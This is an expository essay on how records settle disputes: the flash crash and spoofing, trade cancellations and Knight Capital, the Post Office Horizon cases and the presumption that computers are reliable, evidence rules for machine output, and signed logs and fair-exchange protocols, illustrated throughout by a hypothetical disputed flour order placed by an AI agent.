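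In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. The CFTC alleged that for more than two hours on 6 May, his program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders near the market price and repeatedly moved them so that nobody could accept them. At times, these orders made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the E-mini's order book.

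The charges against Sarao added a suspect whom the 2010 report had not mentioned. The futures data were the best part of the record, but the investigators had concentrated on the largest traders. Most of Sarao's largest orders never became trades. A full log would have included them, but investigators could easily overlook them unless they were looking for cancelled orders.

CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had already concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 report, whose account of the crash starts with a futures sale and which warns that an automated large sale can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. His plea did not establish that he had caused the crash, which is doubtful because his program cancelled its orders at about 2:40 pm, before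 the steepest part of the fall. He was also accused of using similar methods on many other days when no such crash followed. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded from order-level data that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They attributed it to the state of the market and the way the asset manager had carried out its sale.

### Sequence and cause

Five days after the crash, Schapiro warned against inferring the cause from the order of events. Share prices had followed futures prices down, but this did not show what set off the fall. Bad news about individual stocks could have led someone to sell futures first, because futures are a quick way to bet against the whole market. The reconstruction later confirmed that buyers disappeared from the futures market before they disappeared from the stock market. This finding is valuable, but it does not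 answer her objection because it establishes only the order of events.

To establish a cause, the investigators would have had to show what would have happened without the asset manager's sale, and nobody can run the day again. The nearest evidence comes from other days. In CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff noted that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. So a sale of that size was not enough on its own to cause a crash. It may still have been necessary, along with nervous markets, fast traders and perhaps spoofing. (Researchers meet a similar difficulty when they try to find which agent's error made a group of AI agents fail.)

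For the flour order, the sequence of messages is enough to settle some questions, such as whether the withdrawal reached the mill in time. But if the bakery sues the provider of its agent, it has to prove why the agent ordered 4,000 sacks. A perfect record of the messages would show that the wrong number appeared after a software update, but not that the update caused the error. The bakery might be able to test that by running the old and new versions on the same instruction. The flash crash investigators could not run a similar test on a whole market.

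### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to plan a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It covers US-listed stocks and options and records each order's creation, transfers between firms, changes, and execution or cancellation. Each customer has a single identifier across all brokers. When one firm sends an order to another, both must report it, and the system tries to match the two reports. If it cannot, the firms have to correct their errors within days. In the flour dispute, such a system would have promptly shown that one firm had recorded 400 sacks and the other 4,000, but not which figure was right.

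The database's rules also require brokers to keep the clocks that time their automated orders within 50 milliseconds of the US national time standard, and exchanges to keep theirs within 100 microseconds. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to a tenth of a second, so the order of events closer together than that may remain uncertain. This tolerance would be strict enough for the flour messages, which were seconds apart, and would rule out the bakery's clock being ten seconds slow. It wouldn't show how long the withdrawal had waited in the mill's queue unless the mill recorded both when the message reached its server and when its agent processed it.

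The database does not include futures. If the same crash happened again, investigators would have a much better record of the stock market but would still need to combine it with the Chicago exchange's data to compare the two markets.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the SEC approved the detailed plan for the system in 2016 and that the exchanges and FINRA declared it complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. In 2016, the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original 2025 budget was more than $248 million, partly because trading volume had grown far beyond the 58 billion records a day that the plan allowed for. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at roughly $156 million.

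Because of privacy concerns, the SEC has allowed the exchanges and FINRA to remove names, addresses and birth years from the database. Regulators therefore still depend on other sources, including electronic blue sheets, to find out who was behind a trade.

The firms that supply the data have also fought over who should pay for it. Under a funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023, the exchanges could pass their share of the cost on to brokers. In July 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit set aside the approval. It held that the SEC had not properly considered the effect of letting brokers bear the whole cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

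In April 2026, the SEC asked for comments on nearly every part of the system. By August, its chairman, Paul Atkins, was planning to rescind the 2012 rule and change the funding, according to *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026). Atkins also said the SEC would consider whether it had the resources to take over overseeing the system, which suggests it was more likely to restructure the system than abolish it.

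A shared log for two flour traders would cost far less, but they would also have to agree on who pays for it and how much customer information it contains, with no regulator to make them join.

### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

The exchanges dealt with the loss long before anyone had rebuilt the record. After trading closed on 6 May, their officials agreed to cancel every stock trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at a price at least 60 percent away from the stock's last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades. According to *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), these trades involved 326 securities, and about 70 percent of those securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of assets and trade like a stock.

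All other trades stood. During those 20 minutes, about 2 billion shares changed hands, more than 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 pm price. But some sellers whose trades fell outside that range and still stood lost a great deal. If a stock was trading at $40 at 2:40 pm, an investor who sold it at $15 got the shares back, while one who sold at $17 had to accept that price, even if the stock returned to $40 a few minutes later.

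The exchanges could decide the same day which trades to cancel because they needed only the time and price of each trade and the price at 2:40. They did not ask who had made a mistake, what the other side knew or what had caused the crash. As a result, innocent buyers lost their purchases. Schapiro acknowledged that people who bought during the fall had risked large losses and would lose their reward if an exchange cancelled the trade.

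Some buyers could end up worse off than if they had never traded. Suppose a firm bought the $40 stock at $15 and resold it at $30 five minutes later. The exchange cancelled the purchase but let the resale stand, because $30 was only 25 percent below the reference price. The firm then had to deliver a share it no longer owned. If it bought a replacement at $40, it lost $10 instead of making $15.

### The objection to a threshold set afterwards

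The exchanges already had rules that let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but they set the threshold for large events case by case. On 6 May, officials chose 60 percent after the prices were known, so they could have seen which trades a threshold of 50 or 70 percent would cancel. Their own members had made many of those trades. Even if the officials acted fairly, an investor who sold at $17 could reasonably ask why the cutoff was $16.

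The other problem arose during the crash itself, when a trader who saw the $40 stock at $15 could not tell whether a purchase at that price would stand. If the trader hedged the purchase by selling something else, a later cancellation would leave only the hedge. Several trading firms told the investigators that this uncertainty affected their willingness to trade. The cancellation policy may therefore have discouraged buying when it was most needed.

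With a known threshold, buyers would have known in advance which bargains they could keep. In the exchanges' defence, nobody had seen a crash quite like this, and a rule written for ordinary errors might have cancelled far more trades. But the futures exchange already had a similar threshold and would not cancel E-mini trades within a "no bust" range of six index points, about half a percent at the time. In its reply to the final report, CME Group called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling trades in all markets.

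On 10 September 2010, the SEC approved fixed thresholds for the stock exchanges. If an event affects more than 20 stocks, the exchanges cancel trades at least 30 percent away from the reference price, usually the last price before the disruption. For 5 to 20 stocks, the threshold is 10 percent. For fewer than five, it is 10, 5 or 3 percent, with the lowest percentage for the most expensive stocks. Different figures applied to stocks whose trading had paused under new rules on large price movements. In the example of the $40 stock, the new rule for large events would have helped more sellers:

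| Sale price | Threshold chosen on 6 May (60%) | Rule from September 2010 (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| $20 | Stands, seller gets half the earlier price | Cancelled |
| $30 | Stands | Stands |

The fixed rule still treats a sale at $28 differently from one at $28.01. But both traders can work out the result before they trade, and no official chooses the cutoff after seeing who would gain. The SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes in November 2010. In 2013, the exchanges began to use price bands that prevent most trades far from recent prices, so they now need to cancel trades less often.

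### Knight Capital

A costly software failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock-trading firms, tested the new rules on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's order against the firm (2013), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software used the same signal that had once activated this function.

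The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had bought or sold the full amount. But in 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades without retesting the function. When trading opened, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and sent millions of orders without stopping. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made them do the same.

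In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

The program was clearly faulty, and Knight clearly had not wanted the trades. But the event involved more than 20 stocks, so the 30 percent threshold applied, and the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of them. Knight had to keep the rest. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, reportedly asked the SEC to allow more cancellations, and Schapiro refused. If the exchanges had still been free to choose a threshold after the event, they would have faced strong pressure to rescue Knight, because many of them depended on it for business.

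The result seems right because the buyers and sellers on the other side mostly saw ordinary prices and had no way to know that Knight's program was malfunctioning, while Knight could have prevented the error with a second technician or a limit on its total position. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule, adopted after the flash crash, that requires brokers to control the risks of their automated orders, but the fine did not compensate anyone for the trades.

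Knight would probably also have lost under Article 8 of the UN Model Law, because its counterparties had no reason to know that its orders were unexpected. The exchanges use a percentage threshold instead of judging what the other side should have noticed. This makes the outcome predictable and easy to determine, but the test is cruder, since a trade 25 percent from the reference price stands even if the buyer knew it was a mistake.

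### What an exchange supplies

An exchange can settle these cases quickly because everyone who trades there has already accepted its rules. The bakery and the mill could sign a similar agreement, but two agents that have just found each other online usually will not have one.

The exchange also records both sides of a trade as a single event. Its computer matches a buy order with a sell order, so one side cannot have a trade for 400 shares and the other a trade for 4,000. Each message has a place in one sequence, even if somebody's clock is wrong. Most of the trouble in 2010 came from combining the records of many exchanges and brokers. The bakery and the mill have the same trouble with only three messages, because neither log takes precedence over the other. If they traded through a platform that numbered every message on arrival, and had agreed to be bound by its record, that record could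 settle whether the acceptance or the withdrawal came first.

After a trade, a clearing house usually becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If one trader goes bankrupt, the clearing house still has to pay the other. In 2010, stock trades also took three business days to settle, so the exchanges could cancel them before the shares and money had changed hands. The mill has no clearing house to guarantee payment. If the bakery can't pay €84,000, a judgment in the mill's favour may be worth very little, and by then the mill has already paid for the lorries.

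The rules for cancelling erroneous trades would do little for the bakery, because they depend on price. Its agent offered the normal price of €21 a sack and got only the quantity wrong. Knight had much the same problem on a larger scale. The firms would need a rule about quantity, for instance that an order more than three times the average of the last ten binds nobody until the bakery confirms it. They could easily agree on that number from two years of weekly orders, but agents that have never dealt with each other have no past orders to base one on.

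## The Post Office Horizon cases: when one side's log is taken as true

The Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software that people used to serve customers at a counter. The Horizon cases did not involve AI agents, but they show what can happen when one party to a contract owns the only detailed record of the parties' dealings. A stock exchange also keeps the record of its traders' dealings, but it usually has no stake in which trader is right. The Post Office did have a stake, because it was claiming money based on its own record.

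### How a shortfall became a debt

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices under contract with the state-owned Post Office. From 1999, they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, which the IT firm Fujitsu supplied and maintained. Horizon added up the transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the difference was a shortfall.

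The contract made operators liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, or by their assistants. In practice, the Post Office demanded the whole shortfall unless the operator could explain it. Operators had to accept the balance at the end of each accounting period to keep trading, and Horizon had no button for disputing it. They could pay, agree to settle later or phone a helpline. Some who couldn't pay declared cash they did not have, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and courts convicted hundreds of operators.

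In *Post Office v Castleton* (2007), the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. Castleton blamed Horizon and represented himself at the trial. Because he had signed the accounts, the judge held that he had to prove them wrong. He could not, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. Similarly, if the bakery's agent automatically confirmed the mill's monthly statements, a court might treat the confirmations as admissions and leave the bakery to prove the statements wrong.

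Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise.

Asking the Post Office to investigate did not help much either. An MP intervened for another operator, Pamela Stubbs, and was promised a full investigation. According to a judgment reproduced in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, the investigation seemed to consist only of Fujitsu's assurance that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

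### What the High Court found in 2019

No court examined Horizon thoroughly until 555 operators sued together. In the High Court's sixth judgment in that litigation, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (16 December 2019), the judge, Peter Fraser, found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He described the original version, which ran until 2010, as "not remotely robust". Its successor was better but still had a significant number of faults.

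One fault appeared at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, when an operator recorded a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen froze, she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left her £24,000 short. Another fault, in 2010, removed a discrepancy from the operator's screen but left it in the Post Office's central accounts, so the operator would believe the branch had balanced. According to notes of a meeting between Fujitsu and Post Office staff, this fault could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

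Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could add, change or delete branch data remotely without the operator's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, they could add a transaction under the operator's user name, so that the operator appeared to have entered it. The Post Office had publicly denied that anyone could alter branch data remotely, but it gave up that position during the litigation. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified for the operators.

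Operators could print their own branch's transactions for about two months at most, and these reports rarely revealed the cause of a shortfall. Horizon did not alert operators to its faults. Fujitsu kept a fuller audit record and a list of known errors, but operators had access to neither. The Post Office could request the audit record, but it did not always do so before demanding money.

### The presumption that a computer was working

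English courts presume that a computer was working properly when it produced a record, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption began with simpler machines. In *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy* (1964), for instance, the Court of Appeal applied it to traffic lights.

Parliament set a stricter rule for computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a party relying on a computer record had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the record inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, and the common law presumption has applied in its place since 2000. Baroness Kidron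 told the House of Lords that the presumption operates in civil cases as well as criminal ones, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

The presumption is rebuttable. The Ministry of Justice explains that if the other side shows the software *may* not have been working correctly, the party relying on the record must prove that it was. Even that can be hard to show, because the system's owner holds most of the evidence. Castleton could not point to an entry in Fujitsu's list of errors because he had never seen the list. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that the burden is unmanageable for defendants and should shift.

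It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever cited the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Castleton lost partly because he had signed his accounts, and at Misra's trial a Fujitsu engineer testified in support of Horizon. Courts were willing to trust Horizon without the presumption, so the failure to disclose the system's faults probably did more damage than the presumption did.

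### What the government has done since January 2025

In 2022, a justice minister rejected a review of the presumption because it "has wide application and is rebuttable", according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). A new government issued a call for evidence in January 2025, limited to criminal proceedings. The Ministry of Justice suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device merely records, such as emails, photographs and breathalyser readouts. An AI agent's log would be hard to classify, because it can contain both the messages the agent received and its own summaries of them. The call closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

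Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. In March, she proposed a more flexible rule that would let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments, and the bill became law.

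Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the operators, told the House in March that he expected the minister to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He acknowledged that this would leave the presumption in place and asked whether the civil rules would follow, Parallel Parliament reports. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) put hearsay and direct evidence "from the same computer" on its agenda for 1 May. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which it made on 29 June, did not change the rules on hearsay or expert evidence. The presumption therefore appears unchanged, and the government has announced no reform for civil disputes such as the flour order.

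### American rules for machine records

American federal courts require a party to authenticate a record by giving enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Since 2017, two provisions in Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let parties do this with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that the record came from an electronic system that produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), the person certifies that copied data matches the original, usually by comparing short codes computed from each. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

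The mill could certify its order log under Rule 902(13) and a copy of the log made for the court under Rule 902(14). Neither certificate would settle whether the log was accurate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, notes that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and does not assure reliability. If the bakery and the mill both supplied certificates, the court could admit both logs but would still have to choose between them.

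In August 2025, the committee also published a proposed reliability test for AI output, Rule 707. It would cover "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the term, taken literally, includes a computer printout.

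In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to "artificial intelligence" and added a requirement to call an expert in all but exceptional cases. It then held the draft for further study instead of publishing it for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is at least three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Utah has already adopted its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which has been in force since March 2026, according to the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

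The federal draft would probably not cover most of a trading log. A clerk who testifies that an order for 4,000 sacks arrived at 10:00:01 is not giving an expert opinion, so a log entry recording the same fact isn't equivalent to one. The draft could apply if the mill offered its agent's analysis of why the two logs differ.

A second draft rule, 901(c), deals with evidence fabricated with generative AI. The party alleging fabrication would first need evidence of it. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. This resembles the shifting burden in England, but it would not help the bakery if a mill employee had typed an extra zero.

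### Getting the other side's logs

The owner of a system holds most of the evidence about its faults, so the other side depends on disclosure, the duty to hand over relevant documents and data. In English civil cases, this duty usually covers documents that harm a party's own case. In American federal courts, a party can request any relevant data if the request is proportionate to the dispute. The bakery would want the mill's server log for that morning, the update history of the mill's software and any list of known errors. With €84,000 at stake, a court would probably order the mill to hand over the server log but might refuse to order a search through years of software records.

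The Post Office resisted requests of this kind. It at first disputed that Fujitsu's list of known errors was relevant, and argued that the list was Fujitsu's to disclose. The list later provided some of the operators' best evidence, and earlier versions of its entries emerged only after the trial had ended. A mill whose provider runs its agent could likewise argue that the agent's records are the provider's to disclose. Under the English rules, a party must disclose documents it has a right to inspect or copy, even if someone else holds them, so whether that argument succeeds may depend on the mill's contract with its provider. A court can order an outside provider to produce documents, but this takes a separate application and is harder if the provider is abroad.

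If a party withholds or destroys a log, the court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the log would have harmed that party's case. The classic case is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the finest quality. Modern English courts are much more willing to draw the inference if the party destroyed the evidence deliberately.

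The American rule on lost data, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, is more precise. It applies if a party should have kept the data because it expected litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nothing can replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the court may take measures to cure that harm. The court may presume that the data were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

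Suppose the mill's server deletes its logs after 30 days. Once the bakery turns the lorries away, the mill should expect a lawsuit and stop the deletion. If it forgets, an American court could let the bakery present evidence about the missing log but couldn't presume that the log showed an earlier withdrawal. If the dispute first arose two months after the order, the mill would normally face no penalty for the deletion. Firms whose agents make thousands of small deals will often find that the logs were deleted before a dispute arose, unless they agree on how long to keep them.

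### When both firms have a log

Both the bakery and the mill could claim the English presumption without necessarily contradicting each other. If a network fault changed the quantity on its way from the bakery to the mill, both firms' computers worked properly and both logs are accurate. The presumption then doesn't help decide which quantity counts.

If one log must be wrong, each log is some evidence that the other firm's system malfunctioned. As the Ministry of Justice describes the rule, each firm would then have to prove that its own system was working. The two presumptions should therefore cancel out, and the mill would have to prove an order for 4,000 sacks, as usual.

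Error records could show which log is more likely to be right. Suppose the mill's software garbles three quantities in every 10,000 orders and the bakery's garbles one. If exactly one of the two systems made an error here, the chance that it was the mill's is about three in four. A court might hesitate to decide on such figures alone, but they would support a finding that the bakery's log is right. To calculate them, the bakery needs its own error records and disclosure of the mill's.

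The bakery is in a much weaker position on the withdrawal. Only the mill's log records when the withdrawal arrived, and nothing in the bakery's log contradicts that time. The presumption favours the mill, so on this fact the bakery depends on its opponent's record nearly as much as Castleton did, even though it kept a good log of its own. Its best argument is the unexplained thirty-second delay, which might be enough to show that the mill's system may have malfunctioned.

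The presumption covers only whether the computer was working properly. It doesn't rule out that somebody altered the log, as Fujitsu's staff could alter branch data, and technical proof that a log is unaltered is a better way to address that suspicion. The presumption is also poorly suited to text that an AI agent writes. An agent that records "withdrawal sent" after a failed attempt may be running exactly as its provider built it, so presuming that it was working properly gives no reason to believe the entry. Courts would do better to confine the presumption to simple automatic entries, such as the time a server received a message.

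### Whether to keep the presumption

The best argument for the presumption is that proving computers reliable in every case would be expensive. Courts handle large numbers of driving offences and other routine cases that rely on computer evidence, and the Ministry of Justice warns that section 69, if restored, could now cover every text message and email chain. In business disputes without the presumption, a firm might have to pay an expert to prove a €300 invoice. The Law Commission also argued in 1997 that most computer errors are either obvious or come from wrong data, which section 69 did not address. And a firm that relies on its bank's records can't easily prove that the bank's computers were working properly.

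Most computer records are accurate, but this is weaker evidence for a disputed record than it seems. In the 2019 trial, the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, argued that faults had affected so few of the millions of monthly branch accounts that they were unlikely to explain any particular shortfall. Fraser rejected his analysis. Suppose that software causes a false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and that theft or carelessness causes a real but unexplained shortfall in another one in 10,000. The software is right 99.99 percent of the time, but half of the unexplained shortfalls are false.

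Chakrabarti's March proposal largely answers the objection about cost, because nobody would have to prove a computer reliable unless someone had reasonable grounds to challenge it. Stricter rules also seem workable elsewhere. Citing a letter from the minister, Arbuthnot told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. According to Parallel Parliament, he observed that these countries' criminal courts have not stopped functioning.

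Keeping section 69 might not have saved many operators. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that the tills had been working, so the Post Office could probably have met the test with a similar witness. A better reform than restoring it would require the owner of a disputed system to disclose its known errors before relying on its records. The bakery and the mill could agree to this now. Each would accept the other's logs unless it objected within, say, seven days. After an objection, neither could rely on a log without handing over the server records and error lists behind it.

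## Signed logs: what they prove when two records conflict

The Post Office's operators had no way to check whether Fujitsu's staff had altered their branch records. Cryptography makes such a check easy, and most proposals for recording what AI agents do rely on the same few methods. These methods can show that nobody has changed a log since a certain moment, a property called integrity. They can't show that the entries were true when written or that the log is complete.

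### Protecting a log with three entries

Suppose the bakery ordered 400 sacks of flour, and the mill wants to change the first entry in its log of the order to 4,000 after the price of flour falls.

| Entry | Mill's log | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:01, received order | h1 = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | 10:02:15, sent acceptance | h2 = H(h1, entry 2) |
| 3 | 10:02:40, received withdrawal | h3 = H(h2, entry 3) |

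H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters, and changing one digit of the text gives a completely different hash. Finding two texts with the same hash is meant to be practically impossible. If the mill gives the bakery the hash of entry 1 on the morning of the order, the mill can't later change the quantity unnoticed. But if only the mill holds the hash, it can change the entry and compute a new hash.

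The table shows a hash chain, in which each hash covers its own entry and the previous hash. The last hash, h3, depends on all three entries, so anyone who knows it can detect a change to any of them. But a dishonest mill can rewrite entry 1 and recompute the whole chain in a fraction of a second. It can also drop entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own.

The mill can digitally sign h3 with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who reaches the stored log but not the key can then no longer alter the log undetected. The mill can still rewrite the log undetected, because it can sign the new chain as well. It can also sign two versions and show one to its auditor and the other to a court.

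Signatures are more useful on the messages themselves. If the bakery's agent signs its order for 400 sacks, the mill can't turn that into a signed order for 4,000, because it doesn't have the bakery's key. In court, the mill would have to produce the bakery's signature on the larger order. The quantity would then remain in dispute only if the bakery's agent had signed for 4,000, the two agents had read the figure in different units, or someone had stolen the key.

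A signature doesn't prove when someone signed, so disputes over timing need a third party. Suppose the mill sends h3 to a trade association at 11:00, and the association records the time. The association now holds a checkpoint, and the mill can't later alter the three entries without contradicting it. But before 11:00, the mill could write anything. It could delay recording the withdrawal until after it had sent its acceptance, and the association couldn't tell from the hash. The mill could also hide a later change if the association were willing to replace the checkpoint.

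To check one entry against h3, a court needs the whole log, which in practice would include the mill's other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The mill hashes each entry separately to get a, b and c, combines the first two into ab = H(a, b), and then computes the root, H(ab, c), which it lodges as the checkpoint. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the mill gives the court that entry and ab. The court hashes the entry to get c, combines it with ab and compares the result with the root. The few hashes the court needs are called an inclusion proof, which stays small as the log grows. In tests by Srivastava, a proof took 10 hashes for a log of 1,000 events and 16 for one of 50,000.

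An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that the mill has shown the court every relevant entry. The mill could prove that it logged a withdrawal at 10:02:40 without disclosing an earlier copy that arrived at 10:02:12.

### What a firm can no longer deny

Non-repudiation means having evidence good enough that a party cannot credibly deny having sent or received a message. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, mainly want researchers to prove that they ran the experiments they report, but they also define the property for AI agents. Somebody first decides which actions the record must cover, such as messages and payments. The record must then provide three guarantees about each action:

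- Existence: nobody can deny that the action happened or which agent performed it.
- Content: nobody can claim that its inputs or outputs were different.
- Order: nobody can claim that it happened at a different point in the session.

With these guarantees, the bakery could not deny that its agent sent an order, change the quantity afterwards or move the withdrawal ahead of the order. The guarantee of sequence applies only within one record, though, so it doesn't settle which of two crossing messages was sent first.

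Keita and Homan also require completeness "by construction", meaning that the system must log every action before letting it take effect. Telling an agent to log its own actions is not enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. Their software, K-Veritas, records each action at the point where the agent calls an outside tool. The mill could use the same method to log every acceptance before its server sends it. The method works less well for incoming messages, because the server can receive a withdrawal and lose or ignore it before logging it.

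### Two honest logs that still conflict

If the network loses the withdrawal message, the two firms' logs will disagree even if both firms are honest, sign everything and lodge their checkpoints. Both logs will still pass every check.

Signed receipts help, but a receipt can get lost too. If the mill receives the withdrawal but its receipt is lost on the way back, the bakery's log looks the same as if the withdrawal had never arrived. The bakery can resend the withdrawal until it gets a receipt, which usually works within seconds, but by then the mill may already have sent its acceptance.

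Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, explain what each kind of evidence can show. A sender's signature shows who wrote a message, but not that anyone received it. An inclusion proof shows that the message is in a log, but not that it was delivered. A receipt shows that the recipient acknowledged the message, but not that the recipient acted on it. In the flour dispute, the bakery's signed withdrawal and intact log would therefore not prove that the mill knew of the withdrawal.

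### Why receipts need a third party

A mill that has read the bakery's withdrawal may prefer not to sign a receipt for it. If the bakery insists on the receipt first, the mill has to sign for a message it hasn't seen, and the bakery could then send something else. Computer scientists call an exchange fair if either both sides get what they were promised or neither does.

In 1999, Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner argued that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. They related the problem to consensus, in which several computers must agree on one value. Earlier work had proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may fail.

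A simpler argument shows that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange when messages can get lost. If such a protocol existed, there would be one that used the fewest possible messages. The sender of its last message can't tell whether that message arrived, and so ends up with the same evidence either way. For the exchange to be fair, the recipient must also end up with the same evidence either way. The last message is then unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol used as few messages as possible.

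Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that the parties need somebody they all trust even when messages arrive within a known time, so a faster or more reliable network would not remove the problem. Exchanges without a trusted party can still work in practice, but they can't be guaranteed to. A mill that sells to the same bakery every week will normally send its receipts because it wants next week's order. Two agents that have just found each other online have less reason to send theirs.

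The simplest remedy is for both sides to hand over their items to the third party, which forwards them once it has both. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same moment. Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, give the third party less to do. If the bakery used their protocol to send its withdrawal, it would work like this:

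1. The bakery encrypts the withdrawal with a new key, signs the locked message and sends it to the mill, which cannot read it yet.
2. The mill signs a receipt for the locked message and returns it.
3. The bakery sends the key to the third party.
4. The third party publishes the key with a signed statement linking it to this exchange, and both firms fetch a copy.

In court, the mill can prove that the bakery sent the withdrawal by producing the bakery's signature and the third party's statement. The bakery can prove that the mill received it by producing the mill's signature and the same statement. If the mill won't sign at step 2, the bakery keeps the key and the mill can't read the message. If the bakery takes the mill's signed receipt but never submits the key, it won't have the third party's statement and can't prove that the mill received the withdrawal.

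In *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, Bella and Paulson checked this reasoning with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their model allowed any number of participants, lost messages and parties who quit halfway. They proved that each piece of evidence can exist only if the event it records took place. The sender's guarantee is slightly weaker than the recipient's, because the bakery can prove only that the mill was able to fetch the key, not that it did. That may well be legally sufficient, since a firm can't usually avoid a notice by leaving it unopened.

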